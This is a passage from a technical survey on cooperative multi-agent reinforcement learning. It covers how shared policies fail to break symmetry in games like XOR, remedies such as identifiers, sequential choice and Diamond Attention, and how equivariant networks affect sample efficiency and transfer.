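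$$(1+c)\left(1 - \frac1N\right)^{N-1} - c.$$

With ten agents and $c = 1$, the team loses about 2.3 points on average, while a perfect assignment would earn 10. In large teams, the expected reward is negative whenever $c$ exceeds about 0.58. No agent can raise the expected reward by changing only its own policy, since every lane is equally crowded on average. The team needs a way to send its members to different lanes.

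## When does a shared policy stop agents from dividing the work?

The lane example is a problem for *parameter sharing*, the usual way to train a cooperative team of similar agents. Each agent runs a copy of the same network on its own observations. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the method to a 1993 paper by Tan and its use with deep networks to two papers from 2017.

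The main benefit of sharing a policy is more training data, since a network shared by ten agents learns from ten times as much experience as a network used by one. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared nine algorithms with and without sharing. Sharing raised the average return in every environment except a set of small matrix games. The averages were too noisy to be conclusive, but gains on individual tasks were often clear, especially where rewards were rare.

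Two agents with the same policy and the same observations have the same action probabilities. If they sample their actions independently, they may choose different ones, but only by chance.

### The XOR game

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to a game named after the logical operation "exclusive or". Two agents choose action 1 or action 2 at the same time. They earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. This is the taxi game from the previous section with 1 subtracted from every payoff, so flipping a fair coin is still the best shared policy, and it earns 1/2 on average. A deterministic shared policy earns 0, while two agents with different policies can earn 1 every time.

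Making the policy greedy after training helped high-entropy agents in the three-action game, but here it lowers the average reward from 1/2 to 0. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen tested seven existing methods on the XOR game. Six of them scored 0.5 when they sampled their actions and 0 when they acted greedily. The seventh avoids the problem by having its agents choose one after another.

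Larger teams do worse. In Fu and colleagues' *permutation game*, $n$ agents choose among $n$ actions and earn 1 only if all their choices differ. A shared policy with action probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ succeeds with probability $n!\,p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. This product is largest when all the probabilities are equal, so the best possible success rate is

$$\frac{n!}{n^n}.$$

That is 0.22 for three agents, 0.09 for four and less than 0.0004 for ten.

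*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose one action and the second half choose the other. The best shared policy is again a fair coin, which succeeds with probability $2/2^n$, or 1 in 512 for ten agents. The probability is this low mainly because particular agents must choose the same action. If any even split earned the reward, ten agents using the same policy would succeed about 25% of the time.

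Some learning methods fail at the XOR game even when each agent has its own network. In *value decomposition*, each agent learns values for its own actions, and the best joint action must combine each agent's highest-valued action. If agent 1 values action 1 more highly, no best joint action can have it play action 2, although one of the game's two solutions does. If neither agent values one action above the other, all four joint actions must be rated equally good. Fu and colleagues conclude that value decomposition can't represent this game's payoffs, whether or not the agents share a network. Policy gradient methods with separate policies avoid this problem and learn one of the two solutions.

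Fu and colleagues also built a longer version called *Bridge*. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and must swap places, so one has to step aside. Separate policies reached the best possible score of −0.48. A shared policy scored −0.64, and QMIX, a value decomposition method, scored −1.18. The shared policy probably did better here than in the XOR game because it had more than one chance. Once one agent happens to advance while the other waits, the two are in different situations and can act differently.

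### What identical machines cannot do

Computer scientists met this problem long before multi-agent learning, in networks of identical processors that must elect a leader. Angluin proved in 1980 that this can be impossible. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe her argument for a ring of four processors. Opposite processors start in the same state, run the same program and receive the same messages, so they remain in the same state, and if one declares itself the leader, the opposite one does too.

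The same reasoning works in any symmetric network. If equivalent processors are in the same state, they send the same messages. Their neighbours are equivalent too, so they also receive the same messages and move to the same next state. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) states this as a lemma and lists coin tosses and identities as two ways to break the symmetry.

The result assumes that the processors run the same deterministic program from the same starting state, have no identifiers, and occupy equivalent positions in the network. It also assumes that they act in step, or at least that nothing prevents them from doing so. For learning agents, the counterpart of "the same state" is the same history of observations and actions, so two taxis that start in different streets don't meet this condition.

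Private randomness helps more when the agents can respond to each other's draws before they act. In the XOR game they can't, so they succeed half the time. If they could announce their coin tosses first, they could keep tossing until the results differed, and the agent with heads would then take action 1. The chance that they are still tied after $k$ rounds is $2^{-k}$.

Itai and Rodeh use this idea to elect a leader in a ring of any known size. At the start of each phase, each of the $a$ remaining processors becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$. Every candidate sends a message around the ring, so all the processors can count the candidates. If there is exactly one, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they continue to the next phase, and if there are none, the same processors try again. Two processors need two phases on average, and large rings need only about 2.44.

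The randomness also has to come from separate sources. A common coin would have helped in the three-action game, where the players had to match, but it is useless in the XOR game because both agents would see the same result and take the same action. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) proves that identical machines that communicate by broadcast can elect a leader if and only if at least one machine has a random source that it shares with no other machine.

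Private, numbered channels between the machines relax this condition. Suppose two machines share one source and three share another. With broadcast alone, no machine can be singled out as leader, but with private channels, the two can pair off with two of the three, leaving one machine as the leader. The machines can choose a leader under every numbering of the channels exactly when the group sizes have no common divisor above 1.

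Agents can accidentally share randomness in practice, because computers usually generate "random" numbers with deterministic programs. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a case in which more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had the same randomly generated security keys. Copies of a policy that start from the same random seed could likewise generate the same random numbers.

### Telling the agents apart

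The simplest remedy is to add an identifier, such as the agent's number, to each agent's observations. The agents still share one network, but it can hold a different policy for each number, so in principle it can represent anything that separate networks can. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) proves the same for a single agent whose task has several phases, and attributes any difference in results to how well each design learns.

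Fu and colleagues compared three designs in battles from the strategy game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit. The table shows median win rates over six runs.

| Battle | Shared network with identifiers | Shared network without identifiers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five marines against six | 89.1% | 35.3% | 44.4% |
| Eight mixed units against nine | 84.4% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
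| Six hydralisks against eight zealots | 88.3% | 79.9% | 11.4% |
| Ten mixed units against twelve | 90.6% | 92.3% | 13.0% |

The first and last columns also appear in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), which presents the difference between them as the benefit of parameter sharing. The middle column shows that in the first two battles, most or all of that benefit came from the identifiers. With the marines, sharing without identifiers did worse than separate networks.

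In the other two battles, identifiers mattered little. The ten mixed units have different abilities, which may already tell them apart. But the six hydralisks are all alike and gained only about 8 points from identifiers, so identical units don't always need identifiers. Their positions on the battlefield may be enough to tell them apart.

Separate networks guarantee that agents can differ, but each network learns only from its own agent's experience. Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results of separate networks in large teams to the number of parameters. Separate networks did better in small teams. They clearly beat a shared network with identifiers in three of six football exercises and did worse in one. Fu and colleagues recommend always giving the policy some agent-specific information and trying separate networks when the team is small.

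Agents can also choose in sequence. The first agent picks an action, and each later agent sees all the earlier choices before making its own. For two agents, the joint policy becomes

$$\pi(a^1, a^2) = \pi(a^1)\,\pi(a^2 \mid a^1).$$

A sequential policy can represent any behaviour of a central controller, including an even mix of several solutions. In the four-agent permutation game, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn a reward. Fu and colleagues' sequential policy learned to use all 24, while separate policies converged on only one.

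Sequential choice requires a round of communication for each agent and slows learning in large teams. It also requires an order, and Patil and colleagues point out that identical agents cannot decide who goes first unless they have already broken the symmetry between them.

### Dividing the work with a stranger

A remedy that works within one team may still fail with partners from another training run. The table shows the expected reward in the XOR game, assuming that half of all runs end with one convention and half with the opposite one.

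| Remedy | What it requires | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private coin tosses | Nothing more | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identifiers or separate networks | Someone to number the agents | 1 | 0.5 |
| Random numbers announced before acting | A broadcast | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sequential choice | An order, and sight of earlier actions | 1 | 1, if the second agent can respond to either action |

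Identifiers distinguish the agents but don't determine which action each should take, so partners trained in different runs can clash like the taxis in the first section. Random numbers have the same problem, because the agent with the higher number may learn to take action 1 in one run, while the agent with the lower number learns to take it in another.

Sequential choice avoids this because the second agent can see the first agent's action and choose the other one, but it must have learned both responses. If the first agent always chose action 1 in training, the second may not respond correctly when a partner it hasn't trained with chooses action 2. This is one practical reason to train sequential policies that cover all the solutions.

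### Random ranks and Diamond Attention

Random numbers can serve as identifiers when agents have none. *Sublinear Bounds for Randomized Leader Election* (2012) notes that algorithms for anonymous networks often use random ranks to give the processors unique identifiers. Patil and colleagues built this technique into a neural network called *Diamond Attention* in May 2026.

An attention layer computes a weighted average of the items in a set. It can handle sets of different sizes, so the same network can serve teams of different sizes. In Diamond Attention, the items are the agents and the tasks they could work on, such as landmarks to reach or enemies to fight.

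At every time step, each agent $i$ draws a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the team. The network then adds a *mask* to agent $i$'s attention score for each agent $k$. The mask is $-\infty$ when $r_k < r_i$ and 0 otherwise.

A score of $-\infty$ produces a weight of zero, so each agent ignores teammates with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number sees no teammates, the next sees one, and the agent with the lowest number sees them all. Every agent still sees all the tasks. In the XOR game, the network can learn a rule such as "take action 1 if you see no teammates, and action 2 otherwise", which always gives the two agents different actions.

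The numbers work only if they differ. If each of $n$ agents announces $k$ random bits, the chance that no two agents announce the same string is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{j}{2^k}\right).$$

If four agents each announce eight random bits, their strings all differ about 98% of the time. Patil and colleagues prove that the agents' best chance of success in the permutation game equals the chance that their strings all differ. Their proof doesn't account for private randomness. For example, two agents who announce one bit each differ half the time, but after a tie they can toss private coins, which raises their success rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

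Diamond Attention scored 1.0 in both the XOR game and the permutation game with three agents. So did the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), in which agents choose one after another in a fixed order. Without its mask, Diamond Attention fell to 0.5 in the XOR game and 0.22 in the permutation game. Replacing the mask with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, had the same result. This is good evidence that the ranking, rather than randomness in general, solved the games.

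The ranking didn't carry over to a larger team. Patil and colleagues trained two agents with three actions and then tested three agents. Diamond Attention never succeeded, although random choice would have worked 22% of the time. MAT succeeded in 44% of trials when it sampled its actions, but never when it acted greedily. Diamond Attention probably failed because two agents never experience a third rank in training. If the policy has learned one action for an agent that sees nobody and another for an agent that sees somebody, two of the three agents will always collide.

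Training from scratch also failed with five agents, even when Patil and colleagues gave extra rewards to guide the learning. The broadcast makes a solution possible, but five agents acting at random succeed only 3.8% of the time, so they rarely see an example of success.

Changes in team size hurt performance less in tasks where agents had more to observe. Patil and colleagues trained four agents on two simulated tasks, spreading out over landmarks and collecting food, and then tested teams of two to eight. Performance stayed stable, while two other methods that accept different team sizes got much worse. The mask explains little of this stability in food collection, where the network did about as well without it. Agents in different places already see different things, and the attention layers handle the change in team size.

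The StarCraft results are harder to interpret. Patil and colleagues trained each version on a battle with five units per side, then tested it on one with eight without further training.

| Version | Training battle | Larger battle |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond Attention | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| Without the mask | 100% | 0% |
| Dropout instead of the mask | 100% | 0% |

Patil and colleagues conclude that ranks help agents coordinate when a new battle removes the differences they relied on in training. The mask may instead help by giving agents practice with different numbers of visible teammates, which could prepare the network for a larger team even if symmetry was never the problem. Giving each agent a random number of visible teammates, without ranks, would help separate the two explanations. The published table also gives no margin of error.

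The method depends on every agent receiving the others' numbers within the same time step. Patil and colleagues list this as a limitation, but they also say the system tolerates delays and doesn't need synchronised global communication. It's hard to see how both can be true in the XOR game, where agents that miss each other's numbers go back to choosing at random independently. The agents also draw new numbers at every step, so an agent's rank can't keep it in the same role for long. In a longer task, something else has to stop two agents from swapping roles, such as the distance each has already travelled towards its goal.

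### Which agents should share?

Designers can also share a network only among agents that are alike. They then need a way to tell which ones are.

Under Wang and Lawry's exact test, two agents have the same *structural type* if some relabelling exchanges them and correctly translates the value of every possible joint policy, not just the best one. The types are therefore the orbits of a symmetry group, and designers can define them before training. The test gives only a yes or no, so two robots whose motors differ by 1% could count as different types.

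Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much agents differ. They distinguish five kinds of difference: what agents observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect it, what they are rewarded for, and how they behave. Each kind corresponds to a function $F$, such as the reward function, and the distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

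$$d_{ij}^F = \int D\big[F_i(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,F_j(\cdot \mid x)\big]\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two agents' outcomes are for the input $x$, and $p(x)$ gives more weight to inputs that occur often. When the functions are unknown, a neural network estimates the distance from records of training. In a test with two groups of two agents, distances were much smaller within groups than between them. Hu, Pu and colleagues then use the distances to decide during training which agents should share parameters, and report that this adapts better than other sharing methods.

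Neither approach solves the XOR game. Its two agents have the same structural type, and the distance between them is 0 for everything except their behaviour. A designer who grouped agents by how the environment treats them would give both the same policy, although the game rewards them only for acting differently. These measures can help identify agents that are too different to share a policy, but they can't determine whether similar agents need different roles.

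Sharing a policy may also do harm when agents don't need separate roles. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid and had each repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two agents that cooperate earn 1 each, and two that defect earn 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns $1 + D$, while the cooperator loses $D$. All the agents shared one network that learned the value of each action. The more they explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, and the two values became almost equal.

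To test whether sharing was responsible, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups and gave each group its own network. They measured the largest $D$ at which cooperation stayed above a chosen threshold. With one network, this limit kept falling as exploration increased, whereas with ten it partly recovered when exploration was high. Weng and Lee conclude that limiting sharing reduces the collapse. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee set the threshold at 15% for them and 55% for the fully shared network. The experiment therefore doesn't show that designers who want cooperation should use groups.

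The agents in this game also have conflicting interests, unlike the teams in a Dec-POMDP, so the result may not apply to agents with a common reward. In their other remedy, Weng and Lee kept the single network but gave the agents information about how much everyone was exploring and how far training had progressed. Cooperation then stayed stable as exploration increased, which suggests that much of the problem was missing information rather than the sharing itself.

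## Does built-in symmetry make teams learn faster?

Parameter sharing lets a team pool the experience of similar agents. Built-in symmetry also pools experience across situations that look different but are equivalent, such as the four rotations of van der Pol and colleagues' town of traffic lights. An equivariant network that learns how to act in one orientation can act equally well in the other three without more training.

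### Counting equivalent situations

The four rotations group the town's states into orbits of up to four, so four learning problems become one. A few states look the same after a half or quarter turn, so their orbits are smaller.

The savings can be much larger when agents are interchangeable. If a network receives the agents' observations as one long list, it treats each ordering of the agents as a different input. *SPECTra* (2025), a method for training large teams, puts the worst case at $n!$ orderings for $n$ agents, which is 3,628,800 for ten. The real saving is usually smaller, because swapping two agents in the same situation doesn't change the list. Suppose each of ten agents is in one of five situations. There are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ ordered lists, but only 1,001 cases if we count how many agents are in each situation. As the team grows, the number of lists grows exponentially,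 while the number of cases grows only polynomially. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar polynomial result for the set of networks that training has to search.

Two papers from 2026 use such counts to bound how much data a single agent needs. The bounds also apply to a team if one controller sees the whole state and chooses every action, because such a team is mathematically a single agent.

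*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, from September, bounds the number of episodes in which the learner falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the best return. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{H^2\, C\, |S|\, |A|}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $C$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. On a ring of $N$ positions that looks the same after each of $N$ rotations, treating rotated states as one divides $|S|$, and therefore the bound, by $N$.

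In the paper's ring experiment, an ordinary learner and an equivariant one needed about the same number of steps with 5 positions (281 and 290). With 20 positions, the ordinary learner needed 1,444 steps and the equivariant one 617. With 40, they needed 177,334 and 2,157. The equivariant learner's advantage grew with the ring but didn't follow the predicted factor of $N$. It was 2.3-fold at 20 positions and 82-fold at 40, where the ordinary learner was close to failing.

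The bound in the paper's general theorem is too optimistic because it is divided separately by the orbit sizes of states, actions and next states, which can count one symmetry several times. For example, suppose a robot's goal is to its left or right, and the robot can step left or right. Mirror symmetry groups the four combinations of state and action into two kinds, stepping towards the goal and stepping away from it. Halving both the number of states and the number of actions would leave only one combination, so the robot would have no choice to make.

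Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances*, avoid this by counting orbits of state-action pairs. Symmetry can reduce this number by at most a factor of $|G|$, the size of the group. For a learner that keeps a table of action values, their bound on regret (the total reward lost while learning) grows with the square root of the number of orbits, so the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss below a given level is proportional to the number of orbits. They tested a different learner, based on kernel regression, on a grid with holes to avoid and the eight symmetries of a square. It lost less reward with the symmetries built in, although the gain in short runs was sometimes smaller than predicted.

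### When a symmetric policy can be optimal

Treating equivalent situations alike is safe only if some optimal policy does so too. A symmetric task with central control always has such a policy. If a joint action is best in one state, its rotated version is best in the rotated state. If rotation leaves the state unchanged, the rotated versions of the best joint action are all equally good, and the controller can pick one at random.

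Separate agents can't always do this without a shared coin flip. Chen and Zhang (2024) state in *E(3)-Equivariant Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a symmetric optimal policy still exists if each agent's observation reveals the full state. The three-action game from the first section is a counterexample, because it has only one state and both players see it.

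The result does hold if every symmetry except the identity changes every state. The agents can then choose a best joint action for one orientation and rotate it for the others. In tasks with random positions, perfectly symmetric states almost never occur, so the gap in the theorem may matter little there. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state, which is a more common problem.

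Decentralised execution also makes the symmetry harder to build in. Rotating the town moves the situation at one crossing to another, which may be far away and unable to communicate with the first. The agent at a crossing can't tell whether the whole town has rotated, and rotating each crossing in place is not a symmetry of the task.

### Networks that ignore the order of agents

Let $X$ be a table with one row per agent, and let $P$ swap agents by reordering the rows. A network $f$ is permutation-invariant if $f(PX) = f(X)$ and permutation-equivariant if $f(PX) = P f(X)$. Invariance suits a critic, which estimates one value for the whole team, while equivariance suits a policy, which has to return an action for each agent.

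A standard way to build an invariant network is to run the same small network on every row, add up the results, and feed the sum into a second network. *PIC* (2019) introduced invariant critics to multi-agent reinforcement learning and reported that they learned from less data and could handle many agents.

Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to a central policy that receives every agent's observation during play. Each layer computes, for agent $i$,

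$$f(x)_i = v(x_i) + \tanh\big(w(\bar{x})\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's own input, $\bar{x}$ is the average over the team, and $v$ and $w$ are single layers that all agents share. The first term carries the agent's own information, and the second carries a summary of everyone's. Reordering the agents leaves the average unchanged and reorders the outputs, so the layer is equivariant. It also works for any number of agents.

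Xu and colleagues added this equivariant policy to four existing algorithms, including QPLEX. In a simulated warehouse where four robots fetch shelves, it raised the best QPLEX model's average reward from 23.2 to 44.6. In StarCraft battles with 27 units against 30, both versions eventually won every game, but the equivariant one learned faster at first.

Most of these comparisons can't isolate the effect of symmetry, because the original algorithms let each agent act only on its own observations. In *Spread*, where agents must cover landmarks without colliding, Xu and colleagues even removed the agents' view of each other, so the central policy had information that the other policies lacked.

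One experiment isolates the effect of built-in symmetry. Xu and colleagues trained two central policies on the Spread task with the same inputs, one equivariant and one ordinary. The equivariant policy earned more reward with four, five and eight agents. Going from four to eight agents increased the equivariant policy's parameter count by 13% but more than doubled the ordinary policy's.

### Splitting a rotation into local steps

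Van der Pol and colleagues' *multi-agent MDP homomorphic networks* (2021) handle rotations of the whole team without a central controller. A rotation moves and turns each crossing's observation and the links between neighbours. If every crossing responds correctly to turned observations and messages, the whole town responds correctly to a rotation.

The lower-left crossing receives messages from its northern and eastern neighbours. If the whole situation is rotated 90 degrees clockwise, the upper-left crossing receives the same images and messages, also rotated, with the messages now coming from the east and south. It should therefore choose the same action that the lower-left crossing chose before the rotation, rotated in the same way.

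The crossings run a *message-passing network*. In each round $l$, agent $i$ updates its list of features $f_i$:

$$f_i^{(l+1)} = \phi_u\Big(f_i^{(l)},\; \sum_{j} \phi_m\big(e_{ij},\, f_j^{(l)}\big)\Big).$$

The sum runs over the agent's neighbours $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the difference between the agent's position and neighbour $j$'s, so it rotates with the town. The function $\phi_m$ computes a message, and $\phi_u$ combines the messages with the agent's existing information. Van der Pol and colleagues use the symmetrizer to make both functions equivariant layer by layer. All agents use the same functions, so the network is also equivariant to swapping agents. Each agent needs only its own observation and its neighbours' messages.

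They tested the network on two tasks. In the first, three or four drones on a small grid had to trap a randomly moving poacher by getting one drone above the poacher and another beside the poacher. The drones could not see each other and could send messages only at close range. In the second, four traffic lights had to keep waiting times short as cars arrived on eight roads.

The main baseline was an ordinary message-passing network, which treats agents as interchangeable but doesn't treat rotated versions of a situation as equivalent. Two other baselines added rotated training data, one using a single random rotation at a time and the other using all four. In both tasks, the equivariant network learned good policies in fewer steps than all three baselines. The difference was clearest in traffic control, where rotated data helped only slightly. Because the main baseline already ignored agent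 order, the gain comes from how the equivariant network handles rotations.

In a more recent application, *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems*, Bou Chaaya and Bennis (2026) train roadside base stations to aim radio beams at passing cars. Rotating the cars' positions should rearrange the choice of beams, but the stations can't use this symmetry directly because they receive camera images and radio measurements, and the radio measurements don't rotate in any simple way. Each station therefore first learns to estimate the cars' positions, to within 1.5 metres on average, and passes them to an equivariant message-passing policy. In simulation, this policy performed more than 50% better than standard methods.

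### Rotations by any angle

Symmetry under four rotations suits a grid, but drones can turn by any angle. Chen and Zhang built actor-critic methods that respect all rotations, reflections and shifts in three dimensions. In actor-critic methods, a critic guides the training of a policy network, the actor. The methods represent a scene as a cloud of points, one for each agent or object, and process it with an equivariant message-passing network called SEGNN.

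In simple navigation, pushing and chasing tasks, an equivariant critic alone beat both an ordinary network and one with a permutation-invariant critic. Making the actor equivariant too helped further in four of the tasks. The gain depended on how much symmetry a task had, and it disappeared in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, which has little. In StarCraft, where the enemy's behaviour and movement limited to four compass directions break the symmetry, the equivariant critic helped in one of two battles.

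Chen and Zhang also measured how closely ordinary actors followed the symmetry. In the navigation task, these actors became more consistent under rotations and shifts as training went on. Equivariant networks have this consistency from the start, which may be why their advantage is largest early in training.

A badly designed equivariant network can slow learning down, however. McClellan, Haghani and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance*, found this problem in a popular design called EGNN. Each layer updates an agent's coordinates $u_i$ by

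$$u_i^{(l+1)} = u_i^{(l)} + c \sum_{j \neq i} \big(u_i^{(l)} - u_j^{(l)}\big)\, \phi\big(m_{ij}\big),$$

where $c$ is a constant, $m_{ij}$ is the message between agents $i$ and $j$, and $\phi$ is a small network. Before training, $\phi$ has random weights and averages about zero, so the output is roughly the input. If the input is the agent's position and the output is its movement, the agent starts out by moving away from the origin.

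In McClellan and colleagues' example, an agent at position 2 has to reach 0 in steps of 0.25. Its movements are random with a mean equal to its position and a standard deviation of 1, so its first step goes the right way about 2% of the time. The chance of eight correct steps in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If the task gives no reward until the agent reaches 0, it might never learn.

Their remedy, *E2GN2*, multiplies the first term by the output of another small network:

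$$u_i^{(l+1)} = u_i^{(l)}\, \phi_2(m_i) + c \sum_{j \neq i} \big(u_i^{(l)} - u_j^{(l)}\big)\, \phi\big(m_{ij}\big).$$

Here $m_i$ is the sum of the agent's messages. The new factor also averages about zero at first, so early movements have no preferred direction. It is a single number that doesn't change when the scene rotates, so the layer remains equivariant under rotations and reflections. The layer loses EGNN's equivariance under shifts, but that property was unhelpful here because moving an agent 10 units to the right would have added 10 to its movement.

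McClellan and colleagues tested E2GN2 in SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft battles with random units and starting positions. They let units move in any direction and see the whole battlefield. With the Terran army, E2GN2 won 40% of battles after about 1.25 million steps. An ordinary graph network needed about 5 million steps to reach 40%, and a plain network levelled off near 30% after 10 million. With the Protoss army, E2GN2 reached 40% after 2.5 million steps, while neither other network did within 10 million.

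### Steps and hours

Learning from fewer steps of experience does not always take less computing time. In McClellan and colleagues' tests, Chen and Zhang's method took nearly four hours to process a million steps, while E2GN2 took less than one hour.

In *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) build in symmetry without special equivariant layers. Their method, *LEGO*, gives each robot its own coordinate system, with the robot at the origin, the first axis pointing in its direction of travel, and the second pointing to the side where most of its visible neighbours are. Rotating or reflecting the whole scene moves these axes with it, so the robot's description of the scene stays the same. An ordinary network picks an action in these coordinates, and the program converts it back to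 the original coordinates.

The guarantee fails when the scene doesn't determine the axes. For example, a stationary robot has no direction of travel, so the program uses a fixed compass direction instead.

With three agents in Spread, training for two million steps took 278 seconds with MAPPO, a standard method in which PPO agents train with a centralised critic. The same training took 378 seconds with LEGO and 18.2 hours with SEGNN. LEGO and SEGNN learned fastest per step, and LEGO reached the highest final reward. The agents did worse when Wang and colleagues used only the local coordinates or only the graph network, so the gain came from combining them.

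### New layouts and new team sizes

A symmetric policy should also work in rotated or mirrored versions of the situations where it trained. McClellan and colleagues tested this by training armies that always started on the left of the map, then starting them on the right. The table shows their win rates.

| Army | Network | Left (training) | Right | All sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | E2GN2 | 57% | 55% | 63% |
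| Terran | Ordinary graph network | 51% | 11% | 32% |
| Terran | Plain network | 33% | 12% | 24% |
| Zerg | E2GN2 | 35% | 32% | 29% |
| Zerg | Ordinary graph network | 40% | 7% | 21% |
| Zerg | Plain network | 21% | 5% | 12% |

The ordinary graph network did better than the equivariant one for the Zerg army on the left but lost most of its skill on the right. This result strongly supports building in symmetry, but it is expected because the equivariant network is designed to be unaffected by exactly this kind of change in layout. It doesn't show that equivariant teams cope better with other changes, such as a new type of enemy.

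Transfer to other team sizes has a different cause, which is that a graph network can take in any number of agents whether or not it respects rotations. When McClellan and colleagues enlarged teams from five to eight, E2GN2's win rate fell from 69% to 54% with the Terran army and from 36% to 18% with the Zerg. The ordinary graph network's win rate fell from 45% to 32% with the Terran and from 28% to 15% with the Zerg. E2GN2 usually won more, but both networks' win rates fell by similar proportions.

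Wang and colleagues trained teams of four in Spread and tested them at other team sizes without further training. They compared these teams with teams trained at each of those sizes. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Agents at test | LEGO, trained with four | SEGNN, trained with four | PIC, trained at test size | MAPPO, trained at test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10.6 | −47.9 | −9.8 | −9.2 |
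| 3 | −23.8 | −148.2 | −42.7 | −43.4 |
| 5 | −79.8 | −282.9 | −191.4 | −216.3 |
| 6 | −114.6 | −859.2 | −297.3 | −378.0 |

LEGO scored −196.5 when it trained with six agents from scratch, and it did better with six agents after training with four. Large teams are hard to train, so starting with a small team can work better. A team of eight scored −360.3 when trained from scratch and −150.7 when it started with a policy from a team of four and then trained at full size.

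SEGNN is also equivariant, but it transferred badly in this study. In earlier work, Chen and Zhang found that SEGNN teams trained with three agents could move to six and immediately perform almost as well as ordinary networks fully trained with six. The two studies used different training algorithms, so training details may affect transfer between team sizes as much as symmetry does.

Wang and colleagues also flew their policy on small drones, with two pursuers chasing one evader. When they switched off one pursuer partway through, the other kept chasing. The demonstration covered only a few flights and included no comparison method.

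### Partners from another run

In all of these transfer tests, the agents on a team came from the same training run. When a policy trained for five agents runs a team of eight, for example, all eight agents have the same habits. The tests therefore don't measure whether an agent could work with a partner that learned different habits.

Van der Pol, Chen, McClellan, Xu, Wang and their colleagues based their main results on such teams, and none reported cross-play between teammates. Wang and colleagues tested pursuers trained with one method against evaders trained with another, but these were opponents, and playing well against a stranger doesn't require an agreed convention.

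Geometric symmetry could still help with some conventions. Suppose two drones reach a narrow gap together. One training run might settle on "the northern drone goes first" and another on "the southern drone goes first". Drones from different runs could then both enter the gap or both wait. A rotation-equivariant network can learn neither rule, which prevents this clash. But the same clash could still arise if one run learned "the faster drone goes first" and another "the slower drone goes first", because rotating the scene, reflecting it or swapping the drones leaves both rules unchanged.

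Learned messages add another obstacle. The drones and traffic lights in van der Pol and colleagues' experiments exchange lists of numbers that acquire their meaning during training. Equivariance determines how these numbers change when the scene rotates, but the same numbers can still mean different things in separate training runs.

The better coordination reported in these papers is therefore better teamwork among agents that learned together. Whether the same networks help agents coordinate with partners they didn't train with is an open question. Van der Pol and colleagues trained 15 to 20 teams per method and McClellan and colleagues trained ten, so a first test would only need to swap agents between existing teams.

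## What happens when the assumed symmetry is false?

The gains in the previous section came mostly from tasks that look the same after a rotation or an exchange of agents, but real tasks often lack this symmetry. In a steady west wind, a drone flying west needs more thrust than one flying east, but a rotation-equivariant network that doesn't take the wind as input has to give both the same thrust.

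Let $f(x)$ be the right response to situation $x$, $h$ the network, and $g$ a transformation such as a half-turn. Equivariance requires $h(gx) = g\,h(x)$, so if the network is right about $x$, it must respond to $gx$ with $g f(x)$. If the right response to $gx$ is anything else, its response is wrong. More data or a larger network can't help, because every setting of the weights obeys the same constraint.

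If the network also receives the wind direction, and the transformation turns the wind along with the drones, the symmetry holds again. A false symmetry is therefore often a sign that the network lacks information about its surroundings.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three cases, depending on what happens to a situation when we transform it:

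- With *correct* equivariance, the transformed situation also occurs in the task, and the right response to it is the transformed response.
- With *incorrect* equivariance, the transformed situation occurs but needs some other response.
- With *extrinsic* equivariance, the transformed situation never occurs.

One task can contain all three. When a printed digit is turned upside down, a 0 is still a 0, a 6 becomes a 9, and a 4 becomes a shape that isn't a digit.

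Only incorrect equivariance forces errors. Suppose a network has to give every situation in an orbit the same label. The best it can do is choose the label with the most probability in that orbit, and it gets the rest wrong. For a finite set of situations, the error rate is therefore at least

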